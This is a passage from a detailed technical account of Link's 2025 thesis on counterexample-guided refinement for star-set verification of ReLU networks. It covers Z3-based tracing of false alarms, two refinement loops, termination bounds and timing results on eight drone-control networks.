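A final leaf with centre c, generators V and predicate P is unsafe if some coefficients α satisfy P and place the point c + Vα outside the specification. Link passes this condition to Z3, a solver that checks whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution and returns one if it does.

Suppose the verifier applies both ReLUs of the example approximately. The leaf then has four coefficients and o = α3 + α4. For the specification o ≤ 2.5, the formula consists of:

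- the four bounds −1 ≤ α1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α2 ≤ 1 from the input square
- the three triangle inequalities for each of the two ReLUs
- the violation α3 + α4 > 2.5.

One solution of these eleven linear inequalities is α = (1, 0, 1.5, 1.5), which gives o = 3. The verifier keeps both the output and the coefficients for the trace. If the formula has no solution, the leaf is safe.

Other specifications require "or" as well as "and". If a classifier must give class 1 the highest of three scores, an output is unsafe when o2 > o1 or o3 > o1. Link also allows the specification to be a union of convex sets, such as one for each of two acceptable classes. An output is then unsafe if it lies outside all of them. A single linear program cannot express these alternatives, so a verifier using linear programs would have to solve several. Z3 can handle them in one formula per leaf.

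Link also describes an optional shortcut. After a refinement, the new leaves often still contain an earlier counterexample, so the verifier can check for the old ones first. Because such a point z violates the specification, the verifier only has to find coefficients α in the new leaf with c + Vα = z. It can't reuse the old coefficients, because leaves can have different numbers of them. The shortcut needs one feasibility check for each stored counterexample. If the leaf contains none of them, the verifier still has to run the full check, so the shortcut saves time only if old counterexamples recur often.

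### Sources and origins

A source of a counterexample is a point, in an earlier star on the path, that the network's true operations map to the counterexample. The trace moves from each node to its parent and searches the parent's star for a source of the point already found. It uses the true activation even where the tree has an approximate step.

An affine step never requires the solver. Parent and child have the same predicate, so the coefficients that give the known point in the child also give a source in the parent. An affine map can send many points to the same point, so other sources may exist, but the trace continues only with this one.

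An activation step changes a single coordinate. The verifier therefore looks for a point in the parent star that agrees with the known point in all other coordinates and whose remaining coordinate the activation maps to the known value. The following table gives the condition on that coordinate, with p and q as the ends of the sloping piece:

| Activation | Known value after the step | Condition on the value before it |
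|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | at most 0 |
| ReLU | positive | equal to the known value |
| Leaky ReLU | negative | equal to the known value divided by γ |
| Leaky ReLU | 0 or more | equal to the known value |
| Hard tanh | p | at most p |
| Hard tanh | q | at least q |
| Hard tanh | between p and q | equal to the known value |
| Hard sigmoid | 0 | at most p |
| Hard sigmoid | 1 | at least q |
| Hard sigmoid | between 0 and 1 | p plus (q − p) times the known value |
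| Unit step | lower constant | below the threshold |
| Unit step | upper constant | at or above the threshold |

The known value is a single number, so only one row applies. Finding a source then means solving a set of linear constraints, without splitting into cases.

For the unit step function, an approximate step can also produce values between the two constants. The function never outputs such a value, so a step that produces one is an origin without any further check. Link's list of cases omits this one, and an implementation has to handle it separately.

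If the constraints have no solution, the parent contains no source of the known point, and the step between parent and child is the origin. This step must be approximate, since an exact step only produces points that have a source in the parent. The verifier makes the step exact and continues. If the trace reaches the root, it has found a counter input, and the network is unsafe.

### The first false alarm in the example

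For the counterexample o = 3, the trace starts at the leaf with the coefficients (1, 0, 1.5, 1.5). The output layer is affine, so the same coefficients give the source (a1, a2) = (1.5, 1.5) in the parent.

The next step back is neuron 2. Since a2 = 1.5 is positive, the ReLU requires y2 = 1.5, and a1 must remain 1.5. The parent star contains pairs (a1, y2), with neuron 1 already relaxed to its triangle. The condition y2 = α1 − α2 = 1.5 gives α2 = α1 − 1.5, so

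y1 = α1 + α2 = 2·α1 − 1.5 ≤ 0.5,

because α1 is at most 1. The upper side of the triangle then limits a1 to 0.5/2 + 1 = 1.25. The star contains no point with a1 = 1.5 and y2 = 1.5, so neuron 2 is the origin.

The trace ends here without checking neuron 1, although both neurons contribute equally to the false alarm. At the input (1, 0), each triangle allows 1.5 where the true value is 1. The search selects neuron 2 only because it comes later in the layer, and that order is arbitrary. An origin is therefore a step that is definitely too loose for the chosen point, but other steps may be as loose or looser.

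### A failed trace rules out one point

The solver can return any solution of the safety check, and the choice affects the result. The output o = 3 alone has many solutions, three of which are:

| Input given by α1 and α2 | Values allowed by the triangles, (a1, a2) | True values at that input | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) | neuron 2 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | neuron 2 |
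| (1, −1) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | neuron 1 |

In the last two rows, only one triangle overestimates, and tracing identifies it. At (1, 1), Demarchi and Guidotti's relevance ranking selects neuron 1, whose triangle is exact there. Tracing avoids this mistake because it can only fail at a step that adds an unreachable point.

All three points are spurious, but a trace can also fail when it starts from a real output. Suppose the output layer computed 2·a1 + a2 and the specification were o ≤ 3.5. The input (1, 1) gives a1 = 2 and a2 = 0, so the network outputs 4 and violates the specification. The solver could also obtain 4 from a1 = 1.25 and a2 = 1.5, which the triangles allow. These values require y1 = 1.25 and y2 = 1.5. Since y1 + y2 = 2·x1, x1 would have to be 1.375, which is outside the input square. The trace therefore fails and identifies an approximate step, even though the network can output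 4.

Link's definition of an origin allows for this. It requires only that the parent contain no source of the particular point the trace has reached, even if some input does lead to the counterexample. The method is still sound because a failed trace leads only to a refinement, after which the verifier checks the new leaves. The real violation remains, but finding it may take more rounds.

A forward run of the network could supplement the trace. Approximate steps add coefficients but keep the old ones, so the first coefficients of every counterexample still describe an actual input. Running the network on that input needs no solver and sometimes reveals a violation immediately. For the alarm with o = 3, the input is (1, 0) and the true output is 2, so tracing would still be needed.

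### Searching step by step or a layer at a time

Link's basic search works backward one neuron at a time and solves one feasibility problem for each. He names the large number of these problems as one of the main reasons the search is slow. It can also fail unnecessarily because it settles on one source after each neuron.

Suppose the specification for the original example is o ≤ 0.4 and the solver returns (a1, a2) = (0.5, 0). Undoing neuron 2 allows any y2 ≤ 0, and the solver might pick y2 = −2. The parent star contains this point, since neuron 1's triangle permits a1 = 0.5 at the input (−1, 1). Undoing neuron 1 then requires y1 = 0.5 and y2 = −2, which needs x2 = 1.25, outside the input range, so the trace fails at neuron 1. Yet the input (0.25, 0.25) produces exactly (0.5, 0), so the violation is real.

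The other three searches undo all the activations of a layer at once. Each activation changes a different coordinate, so the verifier can combine their conditions into one feasibility problem. Here, it looks for a point with y1 = 0.5 and y2 ≤ 0 in the star before both activations, and finds one. Joint tracing therefore saves work and misses fewer real violations. It still picks only one point per layer, so it can fail as in the example with 2·a1 + a2.

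If the joint check succeeds, the trace passes through the layer's affine map without a further check and continues in the previous layer. If the joint check fails, the layer contains an origin, and the three searches look for it in different ways.

### Binary search, remembered origins and cores

For a layer with n neurons, let star 0 be the star before the first activation and star i the star after neuron i. The known point lies in star n. The failed joint check has shown that star 0 contains no source.

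The verifier uses binary search, looking for a source in the star halfway between the two. If it finds one, it continues from that source. Otherwise, it searches the later half. Either way, about half of the neurons remain. When a star without a source comes directly before a star with one, the neuron between them is the origin. Earlier failures remain valid when the known point moves back, because any source of the new point would also be a source of the old one.

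The same neuron is often an origin several times, because when the verifier makes one step exact, it rebuilds the tree below that step and may relax later neurons again, including some it had already made exact. Link therefore keeps a list of previous origins for each layer and checks them in ascending order before starting the binary search. Confirming an origin takes one successful check and one failed check, but each result narrows the range for the rest of the list, so the verifier needs only about one check per entry.

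*Unsatisfiable cores.* When a set of constraints has no solution, Z3 can return a core, which is a contradictory subset that may not be as small as possible. In the example, the joint check requires y1 = 1.5 and y2 = 1.5. Since y1 + y2 = 2·α1, these two conditions and α1 ≤ 1 form a core. A core always involves at least one neuron, because the star is not empty and so its own inequalities cannot contradict each other. Link is based on the assumption that neurons in the core are more likely to be origins. The search considers the stars strictly between the last one without a source and the one with the known point. It jumps to the latest of these that follows a neuron in the core, or to the first if none does. After each success, it repeats the trace to the last star where it failed, which always fails again but produces a new core.

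To compare the searches, take a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Suppose the trace gets through the third and second layers, and the origin is neuron 11 of the first. Star 11 of that layer then contains a source, and star 10 does not.

| Search | Checks in the third and second layers | Checks in the first layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Binary search | 2 | 5 | 7 |
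| Remembered origins, with only neuron 11 on the list | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Cores, if they contain only neurons 10 and 11 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Cores, if they contain only neuron 11 | 2 | 13 | 15 |

Most of the saving comes from passing through whole layers. A trace to the root would take 48 checks if done step by step and three with any of the other searches.

Remembered origins save checks here only because the list contains the right neuron. If it contained neurons 2, 5 and 9 instead of 11, the search would need eight checks in the first layer, three more than plain binary search. The search with cores depends just as much on what the cores contain. If they contain only neuron 11, the search jumps to star 11 and finds a source there. It then has no star from the cores to jump to between star 0 and star 11, so it tries stars 1 to 10 one after another. These counts also assume that all checks take equally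 long, so only timings, which Link measured separately, can show which search is fastest.

The printed pseudocode for the core search has an indexing error. It returns the step before the one where the trace failed, so in the running example it would return neuron 1 instead of neuron 2.

### Fractions with hundreds of digits

Z3 represents each number as a ratio of two integers of any length, so its results contain no rounding errors. Tracing depends heavily on this exactness because it uses equations. With rounded numbers, a condition such as y2 = 1.5 would rarely hold exactly, and a verifier that accepted small deviations could report a counter input that doesn't lead to the counterexample.

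But the fractions can become very long. In his early experiments, Link found counterexamples with hundreds of digits. A weight of 0.1 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number becomes 13,421,773/134,217,728. Multiplying two such fractions roughly doubles the number of digits, and adding fractions with different denominators also produces longer ones.

The star method repeats these operations many times. The bounds l and u in each triangle are solutions of linear programs with long fractions, and they become constants in the constraints for later layers. During a trace, the coordinates of each source become constants in the next feasibility problem. The solver therefore has to calculate with longer and longer numbers, even if the number of constraints stays the same.

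Link tried to make the solver return shorter counterexamples by minimising the sum of all numerators and denominators, ignoring signs. Z3 formulas can't access a number's numerator or denominator, so he wrote each coefficient as σ·η/δ, where σ is 1 or −1, η is a non-negative integer and δ is a positive integer. One version kept the original coefficients and added the equation α·δ = σ·η for each. The other replaced the coefficients everywhere and multiplied the inequalities by all the denominators, because he could not use division in Z3's formulas. With four coefficients, this already creates products of five unknowns.

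Both versions turn a linear problem into one that multiplies unknown integers, and no algorithm can solve all problems of that kind. The solver did not finish in a reasonable time even on examples that were otherwise very fast to verify, so Link abandoned both and kept the long fractions.

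## Building the full tree first, or growing it one leaf at a time, 2025

A trace ends with either a counter input, which settles the verdict, or an approximate step that the verifier should make exact. Link builds two verification loops on these traces. Full-tree refinement finishes every leaf before checking any of them, while leaf-by-leaf refinement, which the thesis calls "avoidant refinement", checks each leaf as soon as it is final. The flow chart in Link's final presentation shows the leaf-by-leaf loop.

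### The two loops

Both loops start with a tree containing only the input set. The number of operations between the root and a leaf determines which operation the loop applies to that leaf next.

Full-tree refinement runs as follows:

1. Pick an unfinished leaf and apply the next operation to it, using approximate steps for activations. Repeat until every leaf is final.
2. Check the final leaves one after another, leaving out those that earlier rounds found safe. If all are safe, the network is safe.
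3. At the first unsafe leaf, trace the counterexample. If the trace reaches the root, report the counter input. The network is unsafe.
4. Otherwise, go to the node to which the verifier applied the origin. Delete everything below this node, apply the exact step to it instead, and return to step 1.

Leaf-by-leaf refinement works on one path at a time:

1. If every leaf is final, the network is safe. Otherwise, pick an unfinished leaf by depth-first search.
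2. Apply all remaining operations to this leaf, again with approximate steps. The result is a single path that ends in one final leaf.
3. Check this leaf. If it is safe, return to step 1.
4. If it is unsafe, trace the counterexample. If the trace reaches the root, report the counter input. The network is unsafe.
5. Otherwise, replace the origin with an exact step, as in full-tree refinement.
6. If the origin was the network's last operation, the new leaves are already final. Check them immediately, stopping at the first unsafe one, and trace and refine its counterexample. Then return to step 1.

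Step 6 is necessary because step 1 treats every final leaf as safe. This is normally correct, since the loop checks each leaf right after finishing it. But an exact last operation produces several final leaves at once, and without step 6 the loop would never return to check them. If one of them is unsafe, the cause must be an earlier operation, because the last one is now exact. Refining that earlier operation also deletes the other new leaves, so the verifier doesn't need to check them.

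In Link's formal definition, every layer ends with an activation, so the last operation can always be an origin. A network with no activation in its output layer, such as the example network, never needs step 6. The printed pseudocode for this step mistakenly starts the trace from a leaf the verifier has just deleted and applies the new exact step to the wrong star.

### How much the order matters

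Full-tree and leaf-by-leaf refinement are more alike than one might expect from their names. After each false alarm, full-tree refinement deletes only the part of the tree below the origin and keeps the rest. Its first full tree is also just one path, because every step in it is approximate.

If both loops check leaves in the same order, get the same counterexamples from the solver, and run on a network with no output activation, they perform the same checks, traces and refinements. Leaf-by-leaf refinement finishes a leaf only when it is about to check it. Full-tree refinement finishes the same leaves, plus some that it never checks because a refinement deletes them first or a counter input ends the run.

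Finishing a leaf can take a lot of computation because the verifier has to find bounds for every remaining neuron on the path. The amount of computation saved by leaf-by-leaf refinement depends on how often a false alarm sends the verifier back to a step above a split before it has finished the other side.

Leaf-by-leaf refinement could also use less memory. A trace runs from an unsafe leaf to the root, so it never passes through a part of the tree that the verifier has already found safe, and the verifier could discard the stars there. With ReLUs, it would then need only the current path and at most one unfinished leaf for each split on that path. However, the printed loop keeps all the stars. Full-tree refinement has many unfinished leaves at once and could process them in parallel, but Link does not explore parallel computation.

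### The example from the first alarm to the proof

In the example with the specification o ≤ 2.5, the first trace showed that neuron 2 was the origin. The verifier now splits on y2 and keeps the triangle for neuron 1.

In the half with y2 ≥ 0, a2 equals y2, and the triangle limits a1 to y1/2 + 1. The output therefore satisfies

o ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2) = 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1.

The maximum is 3, at the input (1, −1), where a1 = 1 and a2 = 2. The trace passes through neuron 2, which is now exact. At neuron 1, having both y1 = 1 and y2 = 2 would require x1 = 1.5, so neuron 1 is the origin. Any other counterexample in this leaf would give the same result, because an output above 2.5 would require x1 above 1.25.

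Neuron 1 comes before neuron 2, so deleting everything below neuron 1 also removes the split on y2. The verifier splits on y1 and approximates neuron 2 again in both halves.

The rest of the run produces the three-leaf tree described earlier. In the half with y1 ≥ 0, the false alarm has a1 = 2 and a2 = 1, and its trace fails at neuron 2.

| Leaf | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Largest output | What follows |
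|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | triangle | triangle | 3 | split on y2 |
| 2 | triangle | y2 ≥ 0 | 3 | split on y1, dropping the split on y2 |
| 3 | y1 ≥ 0 | triangle | 3 | split on y2 |
| 4 | y1 ≥ 0 | y2 ≥ 0 | 2 | safe |
| 5 | y1 ≥ 0 | y2 ≤ 0 | 2 | safe |
| 6 | y1 ≤ 0 | triangle | 2 | safe |

The final tree has three leaves, numbered 4 to 6 in the table, while the exact tree has four. Leaf-by-leaf refinement finishes only the six leaves in the table. Full-tree refinement also finishes a seventh, the half with y2 ≤ 0, before it checks leaf 2. The refinement after leaf 2 then deletes the seventh leaf before it is checked.

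The saving depends on which half the verifier takes first. If it takes y2 ≤ 0 before y2 ≥ 0, leaf-by-leaf refinement also finishes the y2 ≤ 0 leaf, finds it safe, and deletes it one round later, so both loops finish seven leaves. Depth-first search alone does not set the order of the two halves, but Link's rules for ReLU list the non-negative half first, and leaf-by-leaf refinement in that order finishes six.

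The saving also disappears if the specification applies directly to a1 and a2, with no output layer. Neuron 2 is then the last operation, so splitting on it creates two final leaves at once. Both loops finish seven leaves and check six of them.

Even six leaves are more than the exact analysis needs on this network, since it finishes only four and does no tracing. The mixed tree is smaller, but the verifier builds and discards three leaves to find it. A network with two neurons has few splits to avoid, so this example is a poor guide to larger networks, where one approximate step near the root can replace half of the exact tree.

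All three false alarms have the same output, 3. Link proves only that an exact step removes the source at which the trace failed. The same counterexample can reappear with different hidden values, here (1.5, 1.5), then (1, 2), then (2, 1).

### When the network is unsafe

On an unsafe network, the verifier can stop at the first real violation. The example network violates the stricter specification o ≤ 1.99, for instance. If the solver again returns the three false alarms above, leaf 4 then contains real violations, with outputs 2·x1 above 1.99. Every step on its path is exact, so the trace reaches the root and returns a counter input.

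Leaf-by-leaf refinement stops there, after finishing four leaves. Full-tree refinement has finished seven by then and never checks three of them. Growing the tree leaf by leaf should therefore help mostly on unsafe networks, as depth-first search did when Bak and colleagues compared it with breadth-first search using exact steps.

In this case, the values the solver happens to return matter more than the schedule. For the first leaf, it could also return a1 = 2 and a2 = 0, the network's true result at the input (1, 1), and both loops would then stop after one leaf. With less luck, they go through several false alarms first, while an exact depth-first search finds the violation in its first leaf.

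### Why refinement ends

Link describes the method as complete, but he gives no limit on the number of refinements in his account of the two loops. The derivation below, which is not from the thesis, provides one.

Each path from the root to a final leaf corresponds to a binary number with one digit per neuron, in order, starting with the most significant digit. A neuron's digit is 1 if the verifier has made its step exact by refinement and 0 if it has not. Stable neurons always get 0 because they never need refining.

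A refinement leaves the digits before the origin unchanged, turns the origin's digit from 0 to 1, and resets all later digits to 0. The number always rises, because a 1 in any position is worth more than all later positions together. With four neurons, 0111 (7) can become 1000 (8). In the example, the leaves on the path to leaf 4 are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, so this path goes through every possible value.

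With n neurons, the number can't exceed 2^n − 1, so at most that many refinements precede any one leaf. Once every unstable neuron on a path is exact, a trace from its leaf can end only at the root. Each split creates finitely many branches, so the whole process also ends, with either a counterexample or a full tree of safe leaves.

The same reasoning limits the total work. Each unstable ReLU on a path is in one of three states: approximate, split with the non-negative half, or split with the negative half. The verifier never finishes the same combination of states twice, because an approximate step that it has replaced returns only if the part of the path above it changes, and that part can't return to an earlier state either. Both loops therefore finish at most 3^n leaves. Since the verifier refines each node at most once, and there are at most 3^i different nodes after i neurons, the total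 number of refinements is at most

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(n−1) = (3^n − 1)/2.

For two neurons, the limits are nine leaves and four refinements. The example needed six or seven leaves and three refinements, because the half with y1 ≤ 0 was safe without a split.

The argument relies on exact steps never adding unreachable points. Link's exact step for the unit step function can violate this in a corner case, because it includes the threshold in both halves although the function outputs the upper constant there. The lower half can then contain a point that comes only from the threshold. The trace requires a value strictly below the threshold, so it fails at this step even though the step is already exact. Replacing the step with itself changes nothing, so the loop could run forever. An implementation has to exclude the threshold from the lower half or handle this case separately.

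### Late steps and early steps

nnenum always replaces the first approximate step with an exact one, so a path goes through 00, 10 and 11, and the verifier never undoes an exact step. With n unstable neurons, the path to any leaf has at most n refinements. As shown earlier, this rule needs five attempts on the example with o ≤ 2.5, one fewer than leaf-by-leaf refinement with tracing.

The worst cases differ more as the number of unstable neurons grows:

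| Unstable neurons | Leaves of the exact tree | Most leaves finished, splitting the first approximate step | Most leaves finished, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 59,049 |

These are upper limits, and it is unclear whether any network reaches the last column. But tracing tends towards the slow end because, if several steps are at fault, it usually picks a late one, and the verifier loses that exact step as soon as it refines an earlier one. In the worst case, the digits on a path count upwards one by one.

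A different counterexample can avoid this. If the solver had first returned a1 = 1 and a2 = 2, the trace would have identified neuron 1 immediately, and both loops would have finished five leaves.

Refining late in a path also has advantages. An exact step there affects only a small part of the tree, so the verifier can rebuild that part quickly. That step may also be the only refinement needed. Suppose a network has ten unstable neurons, and making the last one exact is enough to prove the network safe. The first trace must then fail at that neuron, because if the counterexample had a source before it, the exact step would produce the counterexample again and the refined leaves would not be safe. Tracing therefore needs one refinement and finishes three leaves. A verifier that always splits the first approximate step could need up to 2,047 attempts, although the tighter bounds from its early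 splits may let it finish sooner.

Tracing helps when the false alarms come from a few late neurons. When early neurons also need splitting, the verifier repeats work, which the heuristics in the thesis are meant to reduce.

### Keeping past origins exact

The simplest heuristic keeps a list of all neurons that have been origins. Whenever the verifier builds a new part of the tree, it treats these neurons exactly from the start.

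In the example, neuron 2 joins the list after the first alarm. When the second alarm leads to neuron 1, the verifier splits on y1 and then immediately on y2 in both halves. This produces the four leaves of the exact tree, all safe. Leaf-by-leaf refinement still finishes six leaves, but it traces two counterexamples instead of three. However, the half with y1 ≤ 0 now has two leaves where one was enough.

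Link writes that with this heuristic each operation can be an origin at most once, so ten neurons lead to at most ten refinements in the entire run, compared with up to 29,524 without the list. The claim holds for leaf-by-leaf refinement with depth-first search, where every unfinished leaf branches off the current path. The verifier has therefore not yet applied any later neuron in the other branches, and when it does, it uses the extended list.

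Full-tree refinement may already have finished those other branches using an approximation of the same neuron. The heuristic affects only new parts of the tree, so the old leaves remain, and a counterexample in one of them can lead to the same neuron again. The order of work therefore matters more with this heuristic than without it.

McMillan's faster version of Blast reused known predicates in a similar way, but an unnecessary exact step can do more harm than an unnecessary predicate. If most neurons end up on the list, every new part of the tree will be nearly exact, and the verifier will have gained nothing from the tracing.

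The printed version of the heuristic also needs a correction for leaf-by-leaf refinement. If the last operation is on the list, its exact step creates several final leaves, but the pseudocode passes on only one of them for checking. If that one is safe, the others stay in the tree unchecked, and the loop later counts them as safe. As printed, the method could report an unsafe network as safe. The verifier has to check all of these leaves, as step 6 of the basic loop does after a refinement. The problem does not affect networks with no output activation.

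*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a comparable rule outside star analysis. At each node of its search, a solver looks for a violation while treating some neurons exactly and relaxing the others. If it finds none, the method discards the node. Otherwise, the method runs the real network on the input from the solver's solution. Link's loops don't include this quick test. If the violation is spurious, the method adds neurons to the exact set and tries again.

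Neurons never leave this set, so if each round adds at least one, the number of rounds at a node can't exceed the number of unstable neurons. The method chooses the new neurons from a "violation set", apparently those whose values in the solver's solution differ from the true activation. For the first alarm in the example, the violation set would contain both neurons, since each has the value 1.5 where the true value is 1, but a trace selects only neuron 2.

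### Remembering where a trace failed

Under a second heuristic in Link's thesis, the verifier applies a past origin exactly only where the same problem recurs. For each origin, it stores a point, the last source that the trace found before failing. When the verifier later applies the same neuron approximately in a new part of the tree, it checks whether the resulting star contains a point stored for that neuron. If so, it discards the star and uses the exact step.

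Whether this helps in the example depends on the first counterexample. Suppose it is (1.5, 1.5), as before. The verifier stores this point for neuron 2. When it later rebuilds the half with y1 ≥ 0, the new star does not contain the point, because with neuron 1 exact, a1 = 1.5 requires y1 = 1.5, and the triangle allows a2 = 1.5 only if y2 is at least 1. Together these require x1 to be at least 1.25. Neuron 2 therefore stays approximate, and the verifier reaches the third false alarm, as it would without the heuristic.

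Now suppose the solver first returns a1 = 2 and a2 = 1, whose origin is also neuron 2. The rebuilt star for y1 ≥ 0 contains this point, so the verifier splits on y2 immediately. In the star for y1 ≤ 0, a1 is 0, so that star does not contain the point and neuron 2 stays approximate there. The verifier avoids the third alarm and still gets the smaller tree.

The following counts are for leaf-by-leaf refinement with the non-negative half first:

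| Variant | Leaves finished | Traces | Leaves in the final tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heuristic | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Past origins always exact | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Remembered sources, first alarm (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Remembered sources, first alarm (2, 1) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Each comparison with a stored point is a separate feasibility problem, so the verifier does extra work even when no point matches. In the unlucky run, it makes three such comparisons and finds no match. One is in the half with y1 ≥ 0 and two are in the half with y1 ≤ 0, because the third alarm has added another point by then. A single stored point is also a narrow test, because an approximate step can be as loose as before and still miss that exact point.

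Link advises against combining either heuristic with two of the earlier shortcuts. If past origins are always exact, the tracing method that tries old origins first starts with neurons that can no longer be origins. He also expects that looking for old counterexamples in new leaves will rarely help, because few should remain once their origin is removed. The example is an exception, since the output 3 appears in all three alarms. This may be more likely in a network with a single output number, because many different hidden values lead to the same output.

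### Reusing what is already safe

Another heuristic, called "safe histories", saves results that a refinement would otherwise discard. If every output the network can produce from a star is safe, then every star inside it at the same depth is safe too, and the verifier can skip everything below the smaller star.

Instead of testing directly whether one star lies inside another, which takes too much computation, Link compares how the verifier built them. Both paths must start from the same input set, and each activation step must satisfy one of two conditions:

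- If the step on the safe path is exact, the new path must follow the same branch.
- If the step on the safe path is approximate, the step on the new path may be exact or approximate.

These conditions are sufficient because an approximate step encloses everything that an exact step produces. The triangle over a smaller interval also lies inside the triangle over a larger one, so an approximate step preserves the inclusion. The comparison takes little computation because it uses only a record of the steps and no solver. It is a form of the covering test in lazy abstraction, but it misses stars that are contained in a safe star for other reasons. The verifier has to store the records outside the tree because refinement may delete the safe part.

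In the example, the heuristic helps when the verifier takes the half with y2 ≤ 0 first. It finds that this half is safe with neuron 1 approximate, and deletes it after the next alarm. Leaf 5, with y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≤ 0, follows the same steps except that neuron 1 is now exact. The verifier can skip this leaf, so it finishes six leaves instead of seven.

Safe histories save more when combined with the list of past origins. Without safe histories, the run with this list also finishes seven leaves in this order. With them, the single safe result covers both of the later leaves with y2 ≤ 0, so the verifier finishes only five. Splitting everywhere creates more leaves, but many of them repeat a case that the verifier has already settled with a coarser star.

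Link did not have time to implement safe histories, so his experiments cover only the other two heuristics.

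## What the experiments on tree refinement measured, 2025

Link implemented both loops, all four ways of tracing, and every heuristic except safe histories, and tested them on three benchmarks. The measurements below come from his thesis, not the later conference paper. He ran the tests on one desktop computer with an eight-core Intel i7-9700K processor and 32 GB of memory, and limited each run to an hour. For comparison, he wrote an exact and an approximate analysis that build the same kind of tree on a single core and stop at the first unsafe final leaf.

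On the smaller input sets of the main benchmark, the best version of refinement settled all eight cases, exact analysis settled seven, and approximate analysis settled none. But exact analysis was faster than refinement on five of the seven cases that both settled.

### Eight networks that fly a drone

The main benchmark comes from Demarchi's 2023 doctoral thesis. It consists of eight ReLU networks, AC1 to AC8, that keep a drone hovering at a chosen altitude. Each has 12 inputs and one output, with no activation in the output layer. The input set is a box around a fixed point, with a radius of 0.01 or 0.1 along each input dimension.

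| Network | Hidden layers | ReLU neurons | Unstable at radius 0.01 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 32, 16 | 48 | 6 | safe |
| AC2 | 64, 32 | 96 | 3 | safe |
| AC3 | 128, 64 | 192 | 8 | safe |
| AC4 | 256, 128 | 384 | 11 | safe |
| AC5 | 32, 16, 8 | 56 | 3 | unsafe |
| AC6 | 64, 32, 16 | 112 | 2 | unsafe |
| AC7 | 128, 64, 32 | 224 | 8 | safe |
| AC8 | 256, 128, 64 | 448 | 10 | unsafe |

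Link doesn't list the unstable neurons, but you can work out how many there are from the size of his stars. The input box has 12 coefficients and 24 inequalities, and each approximate ReLU step adds one coefficient and three inequalities. The largest star for AC4 has 23 coefficients and 57 inequalities, so 11 neurons looked unstable in the approximate analysis. The exact tree for AC4 therefore has at most 2,048 leaves, and the verification problems are much smaller than you would expect from the layer sizes.

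At radius 0.1, refinement did not finish on any of the eight networks. AC1 has 24 unstable neurons at this radius, and AC2 has 27. The exact analysis finished only on AC1, after 38 minutes and 2,660 leaves. The approximate analysis took 8 minutes on AC1 and 29 minutes on AC2, and left both undecided. The other drone results below are for radius 0.01.

### Four ways of tracing

Link first compared the tracing searches, using leaf-by-leaf refinement without heuristics. Each entry gives the total time in seconds, with the number of tracing attempts in brackets.

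| Network | Step by step | Binary search | Remembered origins | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 28.5 (59) | 14.4 (21) | 13.7 (19) | 14.1 (15) |
| AC2 | 16.3 (76) | 11.6 (24) | 11.0 (21) | 9.0 (13) |
| AC3 | 197 (37) | 105 (8) | 105 (8) | 86 (8) |
| AC4 | timeout | timeout | timeout | 2,643 (17) |
| AC5 | 12.6 (80) | 3.9 (15) | 4.0 (15) | 3.4 (9) |
| AC6 | 56.3 (179) | 7.5 (19) | 7.6 (19) | 7.6 (10) |
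| AC7 | 2,927 (572) | 658 (87) | 556 (75) | 603 (48) |
| AC8 | timeout | 585 (125) | 492 (96) | 534 (68) |

Going through a layer neuron by neuron was the slowest method on every network. Passing through whole layers at once brought most of the improvement, and the choice among the three faster searches mattered less. Cores never led to more attempts than the other searches, but computing a core takes time. According to Link, this is why remembered origins were faster on AC1, AC7 and AC8. On AC3, the list of origins could not help because the run needed only one refinement.

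Tracing was slow on AC4. The run with cores took 2,643 seconds and checked six leaves. Building and checking a complete approximate path through this network takes 105 seconds, so even if all six leaves had taken that long, about 2,000 seconds would remain for the 17 tracing attempts, or roughly two minutes each. Some of these attempts only passed through an affine map, which needs no solver, so the solver calls probably took longer than that.

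Linear programs with 23 unknowns and 57 inequalities normally take a fraction of a second to solve. But a tracing check is larger because it adds a condition for every neuron in the layer, and AC4 has layers of 256 and 128 neurons. Z3's long fractions probably slow the check down as well. Link did not record the length of the fractions or the time per call, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown comes from the size of the check and how much from the fractions.

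### Full trees against single leaves

The next comparison uses tracing with cores and no heuristics. Times are in seconds.

| Network | Verdict | Full-tree time | Leaf-by-leaf time | Leaves checked, full-tree | Leaves checked, leaf-by-leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | safe | 14.6 | 14.1 | 7 | 6 |
| AC2 | safe | 9.3 | 9.0 | 7 | 6 |
| AC3 | safe | 87.0 | 86.5 | 3 | 3 |
| AC4 | safe | 2,577 | 2,643 | 6 | 6 |
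| AC7 | safe | 635 | 603 | 19 | 14 |
| AC5 | unsafe | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3 | 2 |
| AC6 | unsafe | 9.0 | 7.6 | 3 | 2 |
| AC8 | unsafe | 803 | 534 | 23 | 12 |

Leaf-by-leaf refinement cut running time by 15 to 33 percent on the unsafe networks. On the safe ones it cut at most 5 percent, and on AC4 it was slightly slower. With remembered origins instead of cores, it cut running time by 15 to 37 percent on unsafe networks and again by at most 5 percent on safe ones. This fits the expectation that growing the tree one leaf at a time helps mainly when a violation ends the run early.

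Both loops made the same number of tracing attempts on every network, so tracing can't explain the gap. Link attributes it to the extra safety checks that full trees require. But his published full-tree loop stops checking at the first unsafe leaf, so a full tree doesn't always require more checks.

On AC8, leaf-by-leaf refinement checked 12 leaves, the last of which contained the real violation, so it made at most 11 refinements. Each refinement adds two new leaves to a full tree, so 11 refinements produce 23 leaves, including the first. Full-tree refinement checked all 23, which suggests that it either reached the safe leaf first in every round or kept checking after finding an unsafe one. A better order of checks might therefore have closed part of the gap.

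The verifier also had to build each of the 11 extra leaves before checking it. Building and checking them took 269 seconds in total, or about 24 seconds per leaf, and the measurements don't separate building time from checking time.

### The heuristics

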